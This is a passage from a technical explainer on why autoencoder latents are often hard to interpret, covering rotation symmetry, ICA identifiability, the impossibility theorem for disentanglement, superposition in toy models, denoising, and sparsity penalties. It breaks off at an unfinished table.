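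Even a small overlap between factors can ruin the match. Suppose two independent factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each have variance 1 and move the input along directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1. For example, each might brighten its own patch of an image, with the patches sharing a few pixels. Let $c = a \cdot b$ be the overlap. The first principal component then points along $a + b$, with variance $1 + c$, and the second along $a - b$, with variance $1 - c$. Their values are proportional to $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$, respectively. This is the 45-degree rotation again, with a modularity of 0, whether the overlap is 0.05 or 0.6.

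Principal components match the factors much better when the factors differ in strength. If one factor has four times the variance of the other and their overlap is 0.6, each principal component gets 89 per cent of its variance from a single factor. Principal components therefore identify factors most reliably when a few strong influences of clearly different size dominate the data. They cannot match the factors one to one when there are more factors than components, which is what superposition implies for language models.

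### What the data can show about the axes

Data often contain evidence about the latent axes that the reconstruction loss does not use. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that look for statistically independent factors behind a mixture, such as the separate voices in a recording of several people talking. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when such factors can be found.

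The axes are hardest to identify when the factors have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data can show where the original axes were. Two independent factors with flat distributions instead form a square, whose sides show the axes.

ICA uses the fact that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. In the example of the coloured objects, each latent of the axis-aligned code is $-1$ or $+1$ equally often. After the 45-degree rotation, each latent is $-1.41$ in a quarter of the pictures, $0$ in half and $1.41$ in the remaining quarter, which roughly resembles a bell curve. An algorithm that searches for the least bell-shaped directions would undo the rotation without any labels.

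Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to their order, scale, sign and offset. People often reduce the dimensions with PCA and then rotate the components with ICA. A linear autoencoder's latents could replace the principal components, since the two differ only by an invertible matrix. So even when a plain linear code is unreadable, applying ICA to it can make it readable without supervision, provided the factors are independent.

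### Nonlinear autoencoders

Deep autoencoders have far more freedom. If $h$ is any invertible function from codes to codes, the encoder can compute $h(f(x))$ and the decoder $g(h^{-1}(z))$ without changing the outputs, as long as the networks are flexible enough to compute these functions. So $h$ can bend the code as well as rotate it.

Requiring the latents to be independent no longer fixes the axes either. In the example of the coloured objects, suppose $s_1 = \pm 1$ is colour and $s_2 = \pm 1$ is position. Let one latent be $s_1$ and the other the product $s_1 s_2$, which is $+1$ for red objects on the left and blue objects on the right. The two latents are independent, each takes its two values equally often, and the code still determines the picture, because position is the product of the latents. No statistical test can distinguish these latents from the original pair of factors, yet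 the second latent on its own gives no information about colour or position.

The linear case also differs in that a linear readout can undo any matrix $G$. Here it can't recover position, for the same reason that no weighted sum of latents could pick out the pictures with the lit lamp. The explicitness score would be 0.5, even though the code contains all the information. A nonlinear autoencoder can therefore score poorly on a linear readout for the same reason that it scores poorly on modularity.

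According to Forré's summary, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that any set of observed variables with a positive density can be written as a function of independent latents in infinitely many ways. They started from a construction by the mathematician Georges Darmois. For people's height and weight, the first latent is a person's height percentile among everyone, and the second is their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. Both latents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are independent of each other, and together they determine height and weight.

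Starting with weight gives a different pair of latents that is just as independent. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as an underlying factor if independence is the only criterion. In an image, that would include the brightness of the top left pixel.

### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result that applies directly to learned codes. They showed that if there are at least two factors, all independent and continuous, then infinitely many invertible functions turn the factors into new latents that have exactly the same distribution but each depend on every factor.

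The proof constructs these functions explicitly. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function of factor $z_i$, so that $F_i(z_i)$ is the percentile of $z_i$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then by the Gaussian value with that percentile: $n_i = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$. The $n_i$ are independent standard Gaussians, and each still depends on one factor.
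2. Rotate or reflect them with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries: $n' = An$. The result is again a set of independent standard Gaussians, but now each depends on all the factors.
3. Reverse the first step: $z'_i = F_i^{-1}(\Phi(n'_i))$. Each $z'_i$ has the same distribution as the original $z_i$.

There are infinitely many suitable matrices $A$, and each gives a different entangled code. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, $A$ can be the 45-degree rotation. The factors $(0.84, 0.50)$ become the Gaussian values $(1, 0)$, which the rotation turns into $(0.71, -0.71)$. Converting back to the 0-to-1 scale gives the new latents $(0.76, 0.24)$. If only the first factor changes, falling to 0.50, both latents change, and the code becomes $(0.50, 0.50)$.

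For any process that generates data from the original factors, another process generates identical data from the entangled factors. A learning method that uses only the data cannot determine which process generated it. If the method's code is axis-aligned for one set of factors, it is entangled for the other.

The theorem covers methods that require the latents to be independent and to follow a given distribution. A plain autoencoder requires neither, so it has at least as much freedom. However, the theorem concerns arbitrary data and methods with no inductive bias, meaning no tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues write that learning an axis-aligned code may still be possible in practice. This requires an inductive bias that suits the data.

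### Does training favour some axes anyway?

Architecture, small random initial weights, and gradient descent make real networks more likely to reach some solutions than others. One could therefore object that entangled codes exist in theory but training seldom finds them. Some of the functions in the impossibility proof may be hard for a network to compute.

The objection fails for one common design, an autoencoder of any depth whose encoder ends in a linear step and whose decoder begins with one. Rotating the encoder's last matrix and applying the inverse rotation to the decoder's first matrix rotates the code and leaves all the other layers unchanged. The rotated network is therefore no harder to compute, and its loss and any ordinary weight decay penalty stay the same.

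The gradients rotate along with the weights, so if one training run starts from a rotated version of another run's weights and uses the data in the same order, it will end at the same rotation of that run's final network. When the starting weights of these two matrices come from a Gaussian distribution and the offsets start at zero, every rotated start is as likely as the original, so every rotation of the final code is equally likely too. Gradient descent is therefore no more likely to find meaningful axes than any others, and with more than a few latents, a random rotation will almost certainly mix the meaningful axes.

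Bao and colleagues mention earlier studies which found that gradient descent by itself tends towards solutions with small weights. Like weight decay, this discourages needless stretching, but a rotation does not change the size of the weights. Those studies also assumed a special relationship between the data and the code, and did not examine whether training recovers the rotation.

Other designs do break the symmetry. Adam treats each weight separately, so rotated starting weights no longer lead to a rotated result, but the axes it favours need not be those of the factors. A ReLU on the latents also narrows the choice, because a latent that cannot be negative cannot represent the difference of two factors. It can still represent a mixture. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are never negative, neither are $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$, and a decoder can recover the original pair from these two. Variational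 autoencoders add separate noise to each latent, which is one reason their latents often line up with factors better than one would expect from the theorem.

Locatello and colleagues tested how reliable such tendencies are. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders with six methods, each adding a term or schedule meant to encourage axis-aligned codes. The seven datasets showed simple shapes, cars, toys or coloured objects in a room, and all the factors behind the images were known. Three of the datasets were variations on one set of simple shapes, with added colour, noise or a patterned background. Every model had the same architecture and optimiser, and ten latents. They trained each method's models at six strengths of its extra term, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed determines random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

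Scores for axis alignment depended heavily on the seed, which suggests that the architecture and optimiser do not reliably pick out the factors' axes. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in these scores, and method and strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the seed, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

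Locatello and colleagues also found no dependable way to recognise a good run without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the other quantities one can compute from unlabelled data had a clear relationship with the scores. They also tried reusing the settings that had scored best in an earlier experiment. On the same dataset and with the same score, but a different seed, a model with those settings matched or beat a randomly chosen one 81 per cent of the time. On a different dataset, this fell to 59 per cent, not much better than chance.

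These results count against the objection, although the study did not include plain autoencoders. The models it tested were under more pressure to align their latents than a plain autoencoder is, which makes the influence of the seed more striking. A low score does not necessarily mean that the axes were rotated, because some of the scores also fall when a model fails to encode a factor. Five of the six scores tended to rise and fall together, with modularity the exception, so they did not all measure quite the same thing. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that different scores sometimes disagree about which codes are axis-aligned.

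Locatello and colleagues also examined whether an axis-aligned code is useful for anything besides interpretation. A common hope was that a classifier would need fewer labelled examples if each latent followed one factor, but they found no reliable sign of this. They did not test whether people found the better-scoring codes easier to interpret.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Researchers have since found several conditions under which the data do determine the factors in the nonlinear case, but these conditions help only if the training uses them. A plain autoencoder trained on suitable data still has all the freedom described above, because its loss does not depend on whether the latents are independent.

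According to Forré, the most common approach uses an additional observed variable $u$, such as the time of a measurement, the experimental condition or a class label. The factors must be independent of one another for every value of $u$,

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i(z_i \mid u),$$

and their distributions must change enough as $u$ changes. The factors are then identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. A latent might follow the square root of a factor, for instance, but it would not mix two factors.

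For example, let $u$ be the day of a measurement. On Monday, two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1, so the 45-degree rotation produces latents that are also independent. On Tuesday, the first factor has variance 4, so the rotated latents have a covariance of $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$ and are no longer independent. Only the original axes give independent latents on both days. The additional variable therefore identifies the axes even for Gaussian factors, whose axes cannot be identified without it.

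Time-contrastive learning applied this idea to segments of a time series in 2016. The identifiable variational autoencoder of 2020 unified the results for time segments, factors that depend on their own past, and other additional variables. In gene-expression data, $u$ could be the tissue or the treatment. A researcher would not need to know the factors but would have to assume that they are independent within each tissue, which is doubtful for many biological processes.

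Another approach restricts the function that turns factors into data. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites a 2022 proof that independent factors are identifiable if this function is a conformal map, one that preserves angles. Rotations also preserve angles, so restricting an autoencoder's decoder to conformal maps would not by itself fix the axes. Fixing them also requires the factors to be independent, much as in linear ICA.

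*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proposes the looser condition that small changes in different factors must move the data in perpendicular directions. For images, this means that the pixel changes from slightly turning an object do not resemble those from slightly changing its colour. Forré reports that the condition rules out Darmois's percentile construction without any additional variable, but nobody has shown that it is enough to identify the factors.

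Sparsity can also help when it is in how the factors affect the observed variables, rather than in the code, where a sparse autoencoder imposes it. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that factors can be identifiable without an additional variable if each one influences only some of the observed variables, in a suitable pattern. All the factors may be active in every input, so the code can be dense. According to the paper, this assumption may limit the result's use. It might hold for a gene that affects a handful of others, but it fits photographs less well because a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel.

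## How bottleneck size and the choice of loss shape the code

A rotated code still contains every factor, and the right rotation would make it readable, but a code with too few latents may lose some factors or combine several in a way that no rotation can undo. The outcome depends on how wide the code is, how often each factor is active, and how the loss measures error.

### Five features in two latents

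A linear autoencoder with too few latents keeps the strongest principal components and discards the rest. One small nonlinearity is enough to change this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it with an autoencoder small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of $n$ features, which play the part of factors. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, and the decoder uses the transpose of the same matrix:

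$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction along which the code stores feature $i$. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Nothing in this loss penalises the code $h$, whose latents can take any value.

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance with two latents. When the features were never zero, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature was zero in 80 per cent of inputs), it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

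A case with two equally important features and one latent shows why. Let $p = 1 - S$ be the share of inputs in which a feature is active. If the latent stores one feature and the decoder fills in the average of the other, the expected error is the variance of the missing feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. If the features instead point in opposite directions, the latent is $x_1 - x_2$, and the decoder assigns positive values to the first feature and negative values to the second. Errors occur only when both features are active. Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, so the expected error is $p^2/3$. Storing both features this way gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, it reduces the error from 0.031 to 0.003.

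With two latents there are more arrangements to compare. For a decoder without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is the cost of features that are missing or too weak. The second is the cost of interference, where activity in one feature leaks into the output for another. A ReLU turns negative leaks into zero, so when only one feature is active they cost nothing. For five equally important features at full strength, with $b = 0$ and stored directions of length 1, the costs are:

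| Arrangement | Without ReLU | With ReLU, one feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs, one dropped | 5 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Without the ReLU, packing never reduces the loss. Even with shortened arrows, the pentagon's loss is 3 at best, the same as without packing. With the ReLU, packing gives a much lower loss, and a slightly negative offset $b$ lowers the pentagon's loss further by removing small leaks.

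This calculation changes when inputs have several active features. At least two features are active in 26 per cent of inputs at 80 per cent sparsity, but in only 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity. Opposite pairs work better for these inputs because each feature interferes with only one other, whereas each feature in a pentagon interferes with all the others. This is probably why the pairs appear first.

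### Mixtures that no rotation can undo

If one corner of the pentagon lies along the axis of the first latent, that latent gets 40 per cent of its variance from the feature at that corner, 26 per cent from each of the two features on the far side, and 4 per cent from each neighbour. No direction in the code gets more than 40 per cent of its variance from a single feature. The explicitness score also falls to 0.4, because a linear readout of both latents explains only 40 per cent of each feature's variance. The decoder can still rebuild most inputs fairly well, because it has a ReLU and usually at most one feature is active.

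Superposition is therefore a second cause of entangled latents, besides rotation. A narrow bottleneck on sparse data can itself produce the mixing, because mixing lowers the loss. Someone who narrows the code in the hope of distilling the data into a few meaningful numbers may get the opposite. The same bottleneck on dense data would have lost three features but stored the other two without interference. (Recovering packed features is what sparse autoencoders are for.)

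Putting a ReLU on the latents doesn't prevent superposition, although it removes the freedom to rotate the code. Elhage and colleagues tested this with ten features and five latents. When features were active in at least half the inputs, each latent represented one feature. When they were active in 20 to 50 per cent of inputs, the three most important features each had their own latent, while the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 per cent, eight features shared the five latents, and every latent represented a mixture of features.

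These networks had the lowest loss of the 1,000 trained at each level, though typical ones were often similar. The experiment also has a weakness in that the ReLU on the latents does nothing useful in this task. If the latents have adjustable offsets, training shifts the latents into the range where the ReLU has no effect.

If two features are always active together and the code has room for only one direction, the network stores their sum and drops their difference. In an experiment with three such pairs and two latents, the network stored all six features separately when they were active in less than about 5 per cent of inputs. As they became more frequent, it merged one pair after another. A latent that merges fur and whiskers may still be readable as "furry animal", so this kind of mixing harms interpretability less than packing unrelated features together.

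### How wide the code has to be

A wider code might seem the obvious way to avoid superposition. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network at many widths on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active in each input. In narrow codes the features split into two groups. The code represented one group well and almost ignored the other, even though nothing distinguished the features in advance. Widening the code brought in more of them, until at a critical width $m^*$ it represented them all. Guo and colleagues derived how this width grows:

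$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E},$$

where $E$ is the average number of active features per input. For their data the right-hand side is about 265, which the critical width should match up to a constant factor. That is far below 10,000.

The number of represented features exceeded the number of latents at every plotted width, and the number of features per latent peaked near the critical width. Widening a narrow code therefore makes the crowding worse at first, because each extra latent allows the code to represent more than one extra feature. The crowding eases only once the code represents every feature.

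As the code widens, the reconstruction error falls slowly up to the critical width and then roughly in proportion to $1/m$. A code can thus be wide enough to represent every feature but far too narrow to give each one its own latent.

When some features were more frequent than others, the network tended to represent the frequent ones first, so a narrow code is likely to leave out the rare ones. These features were all artificial and independent of one another, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results from such models carry over to real networks.

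Language-model activations give another reason to avoid a narrow code. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) points out that neural network activations typically vary along all their dimensions. Methods that keep only a few directions, such as PCA, therefore miss much of the structure.

### As many latents as factors, or more

When an autoencoder has one latent per factor, its code can represent every factor without interference, and the only obstacle to interpreting it is that the factors may not line up with individual latents. If there are more latents than factors, the reconstruction loss doesn't penalise using the extra ones, so a code could represent colour in one latent or spread it over four with the same error.

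Most measurements of how bottleneck size and loss shape the code come from variational autoencoders. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) counted how many of ten latents had a measurable effect on the reconstruction. In a standard variational autoencoder, all ten did on a dataset with seven factors, and nine did on a dataset with five. A plain autoencoder's loss has no penalty for using latents, so training puts even less pressure on it to leave any unused.

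A stronger penalty can switch off spare latents. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers who model physical systems have used one to reduce an unnecessarily wide code to a few physically meaningful latents. But this kind of penalty can also switch off latents that the network needs. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework* reports this for the seven-factor dataset when the penalty was four times the standard strength.

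*A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) compared codes of three to ten latents for representing the appearance of materials. Six latents gave the best balance between interpretability and disentanglement scores. Smaller codes tended to mix factors, and larger ones spread information across too many latents. The model was designed to separate factors, so the best size might be different for a plain autoencoder, but it should have both problems too.

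People seldom choose the bottleneck width to make the code interpretable. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual methods for images: following convention, training networks of several widths until the reconstruction is acceptable, or learning an ordering of the latents. The results of Guo and colleagues show that an acceptable reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the latents are separate. The number of latents is also harder to interpret in a convolutional autoencoder because it repeats the same local code at many positions in the image.

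The width during training can matter even if someone narrows the code later. *Joint Analysis of Latent Dimensionality and Frame Rate in Continuous Audio Encoders* (2026) used PCA to keep only the stronger half of the directions in the code of a 1,024-latent audio encoder. This hardly affected reconstruction or the accuracy of speech recognition from the code. But at 12.5 codes per second, speech recognition was still less accurate than with encoders trained with fewer latents. Training with fewer latents apparently arranged the information in a more usable way, although the paper notes that confirming this would take controlled training experiments. The speech recognition test also uses the whole code, so higher accuracy doesn't imply that single latents are easier to interpret.

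### What squared error keeps

In the toy model, the experimenter sets the importance of each feature, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it is determined by the squared-error loss. A factor's importance is the squared change it makes to each pixel, summed over all pixels and averaged over the dataset. This can be very different from its importance to a person.

Suppose a medical scan has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ pixels with values between 0 and 1. The exposure varies, so that every pixel is 0.05 lighter in half the scans and 0.05 darker in the rest. Some scans also show a lesion, which brightens 9 pixels by 0.8. The average cost per scan of leaving each factor out of the code is:

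- exposure: $4{,}096 \times 0.05^2 = 10.24$
- a lesion in half the scans: $9 \times 0.4^2 = 1.44$, since the decoder's best guess is halfway between the two cases
- a lesion in one scan out of 100: $9 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.057$

The exposure, which a doctor would ignore, contributes about 180 times as much to the loss as the rare lesion. A linear autoencoder with ten latents would encode the lesion only if fewer than ten other sources of variation each contributed more than the lesion's 0.057. A nonlinear one might encode the lesion in a latent shared with another source, but this would reduce the loss very little.

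A low reconstruction error shows that the code accounts for most of the variation in the pixels, but the code may still miss small or rare factors. Weight decay makes this more likely because it can erase a weak factor even when a latent is available to represent it.

Vincent and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained with cross-entropy loss, which treats pixel values as probabilities, does not have the same objective as PCA and will probably learn different features.

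### Noise and contraction in linear autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder has the same squared error but a harder task. In the linear case, it is easy to work out what this does to the code. The network receives $x + \varepsilon$, where each entry of the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The difference between the clean input and the reconstruction is $x - W_2W_1x - W_2W_1\varepsilon$. The noise is independent of the data, so the cross term averages to zero:

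$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - W_2W_1(x + \varepsilon)\|^2 = \|x - W_2W_1x\|^2 + s^2\,\|W_2W_1\|^2 .$$

Kunin and colleagues explain that the noise acts as a penalty on the product $W_2W_1$. An invertible matrix $G$ between the encoder and decoder cancels out of this product, so the noise doesn't constrain the axes any further.

The contractive penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives of the latents with respect to the input. For a linear encoder, these derivatives are the weights $W_1$. Kunin and colleagues show that if the decoder uses the same weights transposed, the contractive loss is identical to weight decay, with $\lambda$ equal to half the strength of the contractive penalty. Rotating the latents therefore leaves this loss unchanged too.

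The two methods do differ in how they treat weak factors. Let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of squared data values along a principal component, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty, which for noise is $s^2$ times the number of examples. The reconstruction keeps the following fraction of the component:

$$\text{with noise: } \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}, \qquad \text{with weight decay: } \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

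Training with noise preserves 80 per cent of a strong component with $\sigma^2 = 4\lambda$ and half of a weak one with $\sigma^2 = \lambda$. Weight decay preserves 75 per cent of the strong component and none of the weak one. A weak factor is therefore more likely to survive in a denoising autoencoder than in one trained with weight decay, if there are enough latents.

### Edge detectors without a sparsity penalty

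Noise can make single latents more readable in nonlinear autoencoders, although the linear theory suggests that it shouldn't. The main example is the edge detectors that Vincent and colleagues obtained with noise. The table shows how training affected the typical filters (each latent's encoder weights shown as an image). The inputs were 12×12-pixel patches of natural images.

| Training | Latents | Typical filters |
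|---|---|---|
| No noise | 50 | Small blobs |
| No noise | 200 | No recognisable structure |
| Weight decay | 200 | At best, small blobs |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 200 | Edges at a particular place and angle |
| 10% of pixels set to minimum or maximum | 100 | Edges, slightly less localised |
| 55% of pixels set to zero | 100 | Edges and striped gratings |

Vincent and colleagues tried ten strengths of weight decay, from 0.0001 to 1, and none produced edge detectors. This fits their argument that training with noise is equivalent to weight decay in linear regression but not in a nonlinear network. Very low levels of Gaussian noise gave the same results as no noise.

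Several networks started from identical weights and were trained on handwritten digits with different shares of the pixels blanked out. The same latent's filter often looked random with no noise, like a small blob with some noise, and like a pen stroke with more. Filters grew larger as noise increased, probably because a network has to use more distant pixels when it can't rely on the nearest ones.

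A recognisable filter does not prove that a latent has one meaning, because many different patches can activate the same edge detector. Still, these filters resemble those learned by sparse coding, even though the loss has no sparsity term.

One explanation is that noise makes the code sparse indirectly. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, approximated the denoising loss for small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and found that it includes the penalty

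$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial a_j}\right)^2 \|W_j\|^4 .$$

Here $a_j$ is the input to the activation function of latent $j$, and $h_j$ is its output. The derivative is the slope of the activation function, which for a ReLU is 1 when the latent is on and 0 when it is off, so the penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for every active latent. The contractive loss contains a similar term.

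Gradient descent can't follow this term directly, because the term changes only in jumps. Arpit and colleagues traced the effect of noise on ReLU latents to a different term, which would average out over infinitely many noise samples but doesn't average out over a finite number. In their experiments, the contractive penalty had no such effect on ReLU latents when the encoder weights had a fixed length. The theory doesn't guarantee that sigmoid latents will mostly be off, because a sigmoid is flat at both ends, but the experiments showed the same trend towards sparsity.

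The autoencoders in these experiments had 1,000 latents and were trained on handwritten digits or small patches of colour photographs. With ReLU latents and encoder weights of fixed length, adding noise reduced the share of inputs that activated each latent to about 5 per cent on average before the number of dead latents began to rise. Without the fixed length, the share did not fall below 10 per cent.

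A code can therefore be sparse without an explicit sparsity penalty. If this also happened in the networks of Vincent and colleagues, their edge detectors are weaker evidence for readable dense codes than they seem, because the codes would have been sparse.

Localised filters can also arise without any pressure towards sparsity or efficiency. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained networks to distinguish signals whose values were correlated over shorter or longer distances. Even a single ReLU neuron learned to respond to one small stretch of the signal when the values were clustered near $-1$ and $+1$, but not when they were Gaussian. This fits the theory of independent component analysis, in which non-Gaussian data contain evidence about the axes, and the nonlinearity makes training sensitive to that evidence.

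However, their networks learned from labels and did not reconstruct their input. Lufkin and colleagues note that autoencoders without regularisation tend to learn filters that span the whole input. The small blobs that Vincent and colleagues found with 50 latents are an exception, perhaps because the patches came from whitened images, in which neighbouring pixels are no longer correlated.

### What denoising provably learns

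Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved what a denoising autoencoder converges to, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Let $r(x) = g(f(x))$ be the whole function from input to reconstruction, and let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the data. For Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible reconstruction is

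$$r^*(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + o(\sigma^2),$$

where the last term becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. The derivative of $\log p$, called the score, points in the direction in which the data become more probable most quickly. The reconstruction therefore moves each input a little way towards more typical inputs.

For example, suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score at $x$ is then $-x$. With a noise variance of 0.01, the formula turns an input of 2 into $2 - 0.02 = 1.98$, which is slightly closer to the mean.

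The theorem holds whatever the form of the encoder and decoder, so we can't infer anything about individual latents from it. If the code is changed reversibly and the decoder undoes the change, $r$ stays the same. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) similarly notes that the probabilistic interpretation of these autoencoders does not involve defining any latent variables.

Alain and Bengio also showed that, for small noise, the denoising loss is approximately

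$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|r(x) - x\|^2 + \sigma^2 \left\|\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\|^2\right].$$

In a linear autoencoder, the derivative of $r$ is $W_2W_1$, so this is the nonlinear version of the penalty on the product. The contractive autoencoder penalises only the derivative of the encoder, so its loss depends on the code, but rotating the code leaves the penalty unchanged.

The edge detectors must therefore depend on both the denoising loss and the encoder, which had a single layer in those experiments. A single-layer encoder can't compute most reversible changes of its own code, so it has far fewer equivalent solutions. A deep encoder can compute many more of these changes, so there is less reason to expect noise to make its latents readable.

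### Ordered latents

Nested dropout changes the bottleneck during training. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, draw a random number $b$ at each step, set all latents after the first $b$ to zero, and reconstruct the input from the rest. If $C_b$ is the reconstruction error with $b$ latents and $K$ is the full width, the loss is

$$C = \sum_{b=1}^{K} p(b)\, C_b, \qquad p(b) = \rho^{\,b-1}(1 - \rho).$$

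Late latents get little training. With $\rho = 0.9$, the fiftieth latent is in use in only about 0.6 per cent of steps.

For autoencoders with a linear decoder and a linear or sigmoid encoder, Rippel and colleagues proved that every optimum of this loss is also an optimum of ordinary reconstruction, so the ordering doesn't make reconstruction worse. If the directions must also be at right angles and have length 1, the only optimum is the principal components in order of variance. Bao and colleagues found that training can take a very long time to reach it.

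In nonlinear autoencoders, the ordering has practical uses. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) mentions fast retrieval and adaptive compression, in which a user can shorten the code and still get a rough reconstruction. But ordering the latents by importance does not necessarily give each one a meaning. In the medical scan example, the first latent would follow the exposure. With a very powerful decoder, the first latent might be closer to a serial number for the whole image, and the second would hold whatever best corrected the remaining errors.

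## How a sparsity penalty separates concepts, and when it does not

Weight decay leaves a linear code free to rotate because rotation doesn't change squared lengths. An L1 penalty sums absolute values, which rotation does change. For example, the code $(1, 0)$ has a squared length and an L1 penalty of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, -0.71)$, which has the same squared length but an L1 penalty of 1.41. Among codes of equal length, the penalty is lowest when only one latent is nonzero, so it favours axes along which many inputs lie. Whether these axes match those of the factors depends on the data.

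### Sparse factors and dense factors

Suppose two independent factors are each 0 with probability 0.9, and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. In the axis-aligned code, each latent has an average size of 0.1, so the expected L1 cost is 0.2. After a 45-degree rotation, the cost of an input is

$$|z_1| + |z_2| = \sqrt{2}\,\max(|s_1|, |s_2|),$$

which is 1.41 whenever at least one factor is active. Exactly one is active in 18 per cent of inputs, and the rotation raises their cost from 1 to 1.41. Both are active in 1 per cent of inputs, whose cost falls from 2 to 1.41. The expected cost is $0.19 \times 1.41$, or about 0.27, so the penalty favours the aligned code.

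If both factors are instead spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, each has an average size of 0.5, so the aligned code has an average penalty of 1.0. The larger of the two sizes is $2/3$ on average, so the rotated code has an average penalty of about 0.94. The penalty now favours the rotated code, which mixes the factors, although they are as independent as before.

| Distribution of each factor | L1 cost, aligned | L1 cost, rotated by 45 degrees |
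|---|---|---|
| 0 in 90% of inputs, otherwise ±1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian with variance 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Always ±1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The last row describes the red and blue objects on the left and right. An L1 penalty would favour the rotated code, which has a modularity of 0. A limit on the number of active latents would also favour it, because the rotated code uses one latent per picture and the aligned code uses two. When factors are 0 or ±1, the aligned code has the lower L1 cost only if each factor is active in less than about 59 per cent of inputs.

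A sparsity penalty helps separate factors that are usually zero, but for factors present in every input, it can make the code harder to interpret than it would be without a penalty.

### When only one sparse code fits

Even if the penalty rules out rotations, some other sparse code might fit the data equally well. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when this cannot happen. They assume that each input is $y = Aa$, where the matrix $A$ has one column for each of $m$ factors, and $a$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. Suppose a learning method finds another matrix $B$ of the same size, with $k$-sparse codes $b$ that reproduce every input exactly. Under two further conditions,

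$$b = PDa, \qquad A = BPD,$$

where $P$ reorders the latents and $D$ rescales them, possibly with a change of sign. No rotation is possible.

Sparsity can separate the factors under two conditions. The first is that two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same input, which holds when every $2k$ columns of $A$ are linearly independent. The second is that the data contain enough examples of every combination of $k$ factors. If the active factors take random values, $k + 1$ examples of each combination are enough. The factors don't have to be statistically independent.

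The reason is easiest to see for small $k$. With one active factor, every input lies on one of $m$ lines through the origin, so any other one-sparse code must have a column along each line. With two active factors, the inputs lie on planes, one for each pair of factors. The plane for factors 1 and 2 meets the plane for factors 1 and 3 in a line along the direction of factor 1.

Training a sparse autoencoder meets only some of these conditions:

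| Condition | Does SAE training meet it? |
|---|---|
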